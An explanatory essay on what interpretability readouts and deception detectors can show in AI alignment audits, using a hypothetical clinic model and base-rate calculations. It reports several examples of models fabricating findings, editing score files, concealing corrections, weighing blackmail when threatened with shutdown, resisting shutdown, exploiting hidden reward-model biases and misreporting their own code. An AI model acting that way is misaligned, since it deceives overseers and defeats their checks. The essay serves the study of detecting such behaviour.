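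## What can a finding about concepts tell an alignment assessment?

Suppose the clinic's model sends a patient's records to the research team by mistake, and the patient asks whether anyone outside the clinic has seen them. The model's developers have found a direction that represents honesty, and they hope this means the model will admit the mistake. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

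1. The direction represents honesty, and not something that often goes with it, such as a plain style.
2. The model uses the concept when it decides what to tell the patient.
3. The concept counts in favour of the honest reply.
4. No other mechanism outweighs it.
5. All of this still holds in situations that nobody has tested.

If the developers are 90 percent sure of each item, given the ones before it, they can be only 59 percent sure of all five, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. The model might still give true answers for some other reason, such as that it tends to copy from its logs, but then the honesty direction would be no reason to expect true answers.

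Probes and interventions can provide evidence that a model has a concept and uses it. The rest of the list is harder to establish.

### A liar needs the concept too

A model with no concept of honesty can mislead a patient only by accident. To deceive one deliberately, a model has to represent which reply is true so that it can avoid giving that reply. A probe for honesty may therefore detect the concept just as well in a deceptive model as in an honest one.

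Ablation can mislead here too. Imagine two models that choose between admitting the mistake and denying it. Both score each reply for how much it will please the patient (0 for the admission, 1 for the denial) and for honesty (1 for the admission, −1 for the denial). Each model picks the reply with the higher total, which is pleasing + 2 × honesty for the honest model and pleasing − 2 × honesty for the deceptive one.

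| Intervention | Honest model | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | admits | denies |
| Honesty scores removed | denies | denies |
| Honesty scores swapped | denies | admits |

Removing the honesty scores doesn't change the deceptive model's reply, because the lie is also the more pleasing answer. A researcher who tried only this might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of honesty. But swapping the scores, so that the admission counts as the dishonest reply, makes the model give the admission instead, which shows that it does use the concept.

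Real models don't come with labelled scores, and a word in a readout can be hard to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues) describes a test in which an AI auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned made-up search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude didn't mention these results and instead reported research progress it had invented.

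The researchers read the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. For activations within the made-up results, the list included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, it included "honest", "truth" and "transparency". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a turn towards candour. That is plausible, but "honest" could also appear if the model were working out how honest it needed to seem. The list also doesn't show whether "fake" described the search results or the model's own report.

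Instructions can also make a word appear in the readout. In another experiment, the researchers told a Claude model to copy a sentence while *not* thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept reached the top five words at some point in nearly every trial, as it did when they told the model to think about it. Similarly, "deceive" might appear in the clinic model's readout because its instructions forbid deception.

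Gurnee and colleagues found some direct evidence that a concept of honesty can improve a model's behaviour. They took unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, added questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model only on answers that reflected on its principles. Its behaviour on the tasks improved even when nobody asked the question, and words like "honest", "ethical" and "integrity" appeared in its readouts. When the team ablated these new representations, most of the improvement disappeared. At least some of the representations therefore contributed to the better behaviour, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of honesty from that of ethics in general.

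### Registering an objection and carrying on

A concept can have the right role and still fail to determine what a model does. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then forced the model's reply to begin by choosing the option it had rejected. Immediately after this opening, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. It was much weaker when the opening instead contained a factual error or misstated someone else's preference.

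The model's replies followed the opposite pattern. After a factual error or a mistake about somebody else's preference, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and argued for the wrong option only 3 percent of the time. When the opening contradicted its own preference, it argued for the forced choice in 88 percent of cases. The objection was present internally but rarely appeared in the reply. The clinic's model might likewise represent a denial as false and still defend it, because the denial is already part of the conversation.

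Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, developers would have to change what the model does after it recognises a transgression, because teaching it to recognise one wouldn't solve the problem.

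Training can also leave a competing mechanism in place while appearing to remove it. In an interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that such edits can instead leave the old fact in place and suppress it. If someone mentions loving the Eiffel Tower, a model edited this way might then say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Nanda thinks suppressed knowledge is much easier to bring back than deleted knowledge is to recreate. Similarly, training a model to be honest could add a strong tendency to tell the truth while leaving a tendency to deceive intact.

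### What audits have found

Developers now use internal evidence in alignment audits, in which they look for bad behaviour and its causes. Gurnee and colleagues give several examples from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

In one case, the model was looking for a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. When it failed to find one, its plan changed to adding a bug and presenting it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the plan changed. "Fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false values, the readout included "manipulation".

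The transcripts already show that the model did something wrong, and the readouts help determine whether it was a mistake. A model that misread the code might also report a bug it hadn't found, but it would be surprising if its activations favoured the word "fake".

A third example is less clear. A tool returned a wrong result, and the model replaced it with the correct value without telling anyone. The word "hiding" had appeared in the readout before the tool returned that result. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described the model's use of tools as private. An auditor who saw only the word and the later concealment could easily have connected the two.

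These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the same words appear when a model is behaving well. In a blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model began its reply, the readouts included "leverage", "blackmail", "survival" and "murder". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so it would have been wrong to predict blackmail from those words.

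The readouts also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. The team ablated the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the model now attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. It still refused in most of the others, often arguing that blackmail would be wrong whatever situation it was in.

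So recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour, but not the only one. This conclusion is tentative because the ablated words included "fake", "sham" and a fragment of "false", which a model might also need to evaluate its own conduct. Removing them may have made the model less likely to reject deception and coercion, as well as less likely to recognise the test.

### Models misaligned on purpose

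Auditors of ordinary models have no known answers to check their findings against, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models that other researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The first model's developers trained it on invented documents about ways to cheat and then rewarded it on coding tasks, where it began to cheat often and to misbehave in other ways. Safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The team gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, and made the reply begin with "I". They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten words. All three misaligned stages produced many of these words, while a clean version of the model produced almost none.

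Words like "trick" were already common after the model had trained on the documents about cheating, before it had received any reward for cheating. This could be an early warning that the documents had given the model a disposition to cheat. It could also mean that reading about cheating makes a model associate coding with such words. The count of these words rose after the coding rewards and fell somewhat after safety training, as one would expect if it partly reflected a disposition to cheat.

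On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of deception at any stage. This was consistent with what the model had learned, since its misalignment was limited to coding. But an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have seen polite answers and no sign of deception in the readouts, and could have concluded that the model was honest everywhere.

The second model had a hidden goal. Its developers had taught it that reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, have fixed biases, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23, but not in the readouts of a version without the hidden goal. The older logit lens found neither word at the start of the misaligned model's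 replies to ordinary requests or to questions about itself.

This is an impressive result for a screening tool, because the questions gave no hint of the goal. But the researchers knew which two words to count. In the examples they show, "reward" and "bias" appear among more ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the goal would have to pick them out. Comparing the model with an earlier version could help, as long as the earlier version didn't have the same goal.

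### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the clinic buys a detector for deception and runs it on every conversation. The detector catches 95 percent of deceptive conversations and gives a false alarm on 2 percent of the others. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, this is what happens in 100,000 conversations:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
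| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 4.5 percent. In general,

P(deceptive | alarm) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *s* is the share of deceptive conversations that the detector catches, *f* is its false-alarm rate, and *b* is the *base rate*, the share of all conversations that are deceptive.

The detector is still useful. A flagged conversation is about 45 times more likely to contain deception than one picked at random, and the clinic can read the 2,093 flagged conversations much faster than all 100,000. But the clinic shouldn't withdraw the model because of a single alarm.

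The same detector would look far better in a laboratory test where half of the conversations were deceptive, because 98 percent of its alarms would be correct. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models have this advantage, since the researchers make sure there is something to find. To estimate what share of alarms would be correct in ordinary use, developers also need to measure how often the detector goes off on a large and varied collection of harmless conversations.

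A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 69 percent of the conversations that both flagged would be deceptive. Two probes trained on the same labelled texts are unlikely to make independent errors. If both respond to the word "secret", the second will mostly repeat the first one's false alarms.

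The choice of detector also depends on what the clinic can label. Since trained classifiers usually beat Shone and Dunlap's neurons at finding harmful text, a clinic with thousands of labelled conversations would probably do better with a classifier. The neurons may be more useful when the clinic has few examples or doesn't know what kind of deception to look for.

Somebody then has to investigate the alarms. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that appeared to resist being switched off while it was solving maths problems. Nanda had worried that this might be a real sign of danger. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared, so nobody had to examine the model's activations.

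People who expect false alarms can also dismiss real ones. When peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, the model cheated on almost none of them. In the few runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what its solution did. Its explanations were so convincing that peralice, who had only skimmed those runs, at first thought the grader was faulty.

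### When nothing turns up

The more kinds of deception the clinic's detector can find, the more reassured the developers should be when it finds none.

Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that the model has some mechanism for deceiving patients. They examine it with a method that has the same error rates as the detector, but only for the mechanisms it covers. If *c* is the share of possible mechanisms that it covers, and *b* is now the 20 percent chance they started with, then

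P(deceptive | nothing found) = *b*(1 − *cs*) / [*b*(1 − *cs*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

| Mechanisms covered | Chance of deception after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| All | 1.3% |
| Half | 12% |
| One in ten | 19% |

A clean result nearly settles an alignment assessment if the method covers all of the model's mechanisms, but hardly changes it if the method covers only a tenth of them, even though the method is very accurate on the mechanisms it covers.

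Nobody knows *c* for a real model. The Jacobian lens reads only a small part of an activation, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using that part. The lens also shows only a few unrelated things at a time. When a model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far were in the lens's top 25 at any comma. If the clinic's developers check the wrong token, a concept may be missing from the lens's output because others have displaced it.

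Wiblin raised with Nanda the general worry that even if researchers understood 90 percent of a model, or even 99 percent, the deception could be in the rest. The calculation above assumes that deception is equally likely to use any possible mechanism, so it is too optimistic if training has removed mainly the detectable ones. A readout may also stop tracking its concept if developers use it as a training target.

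An assessment needs to cover situations as well as mechanisms. testingthewaters doubts that results on ordinary text carry over and suggests trying harder texts, including patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, strings of nonsense, odd tokens known to disrupt models, documents that developers emphasise in training, and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. The clinic could add threads from patients who switch languages halfway through or paste in instructions addressed to the model. If the honesty direction predicts the model's replies on these texts too, the developers have more reason to rely on it.

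A search of Anthropic's records shows how a gap in coverage can hide a serious case, although the search examined what models had done rather than their activations. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The automated search had missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic scanned those in August, it found a fourth incident.

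The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. The second negative result is much more convincing than the first, partly because the search was larger and partly because an internet connection leaves traces, such as web addresses, that a simple program can look for. Nobody has an equally reliable list of the traces that deception leaves in activations.

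The target can also be very rare. The wider search found four incidents among 9.2 million transcripts. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would raise about 920 false alarms on that many transcripts.

### From a readout to a verdict

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, uses internal readouts to estimate how often the model recognises a test. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence of test awareness is weak or unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

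Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures are consistent with the 96 percent that the UK's AI Security Institute found in separate tests, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the idea.

Anthropic's scale therefore distinguishes a concept that is present from one that the model uses, but this distinction depends on how a judge reads the evidence. A judge can see that a readout of "test" comes just before a cautious choice, but would need an intervention to find out whether the model would have chosen differently without the concept. cheema's question about how awareness affects behaviour therefore stays open, and the 43 percent figure cannot be used to settle it. The audit underestimates the risk in real use if awareness makes the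 model more careful, but may overestimate it if awareness leads the model to take dangers less seriously because nothing seems real.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about known misalignment, unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It judges severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the models' actual training, and the alignment assessment. A finding about a model's concepts would be only one piece of evidence in such an argument.

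The report also lists reasons why the argument could fail. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, misalignment that depends on context may be harder to find than expected, and dispositions might change suddenly as models get larger. Because of this last possibility, developers who find a useful concept of honesty in one model need to check for it again in the next.

Outsiders can't see very clearly how developers get from all this evidence to a rating like "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 remains low, but he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then ultimately judges its risk categories on "vibes". Internal readouts won't fix that unless developers say beforehand which results would change their verdict.

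### How much should researchers be able to predict?

One way to judge a finding is by what it lets researchers predict. testingthewaters proposes that, at minimum, an explanation of a model should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If the honesty direction doesn't help the clinic's developers predict the model's reply better than they could from the patient's message alone, it adds nothing to the assessment.

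In October 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, set a much higher standard, under which researchers must predict an AI's thought even where it departs from human thought. They can't meet it just by assuming that a model with a concept of honesty will do what an honest person would do. That assumption is often right, because models resemble people in many ways, but it fails in cases like that of Opus 4.6, which corrected a tool's result and told nobody. Researchers would have to use what they know about the model's internals to predict both that it would correct the result and that it wouldn't tell anyone.

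No current readout comes close to doing this in general, but the standard suits alignment well. Developers need little help predicting what a model will do when it acts like a decent person. Most of the cases that could do harm are ones where they expect it to act that way and it doesn't. For a narrower decision, such as which conversations to read first, the clinic can use a detector that falls far short of the standard.

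The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working towards predictions of this demanding kind. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, sets out a plan to find mechanistic explanations of what a network does during training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. For example, if a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, an explanation of why it was truthful in training should let researchers predict that it will stop afterwards.

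Nobody can currently do anything like this for a large model. The essay gives an example of a much easier problem that is also unsolved. Anyone can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a certain kind of randomly generated maths problem, but nobody can work out the rate by analysing the network. ARC is betting that every such regularity has an explanation, and that finding it isn't much harder than it was for training to produce the behaviour. Its director thinks the first claim is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. The essay gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

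The case for trying anyway is that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI may break down before AI is broadly superhuman. The director guesses that the chance of this is 20 to 30 percent. Better detection alone might not help much then, because developers could discover that a model was misaligned and have no good way to fix it. Any finding about concepts has the same limit. Even with a perfect detector for deception, the clinic could only rule out models, and if every available model set it off, the clinic would still have to decide what to do about its records.

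Nanda is more optimistic about partial success. In the conversation with Wiblin, Nanda rejected the idea that researchers can trust a model once they have interpreted it, and doubted that any field of safety could offer that kind of confidence. But Nanda thought that finding deceptive AI with even medium reliability would be incredibly helpful if developers combined it with other safeguards. The calculations above support this more for positive results than for negative ones. People can use a detector's positive results to decide what to investigate, even if most of them are false, but a negative result from a method with unknown coverage gives them little reason to stop investigating.
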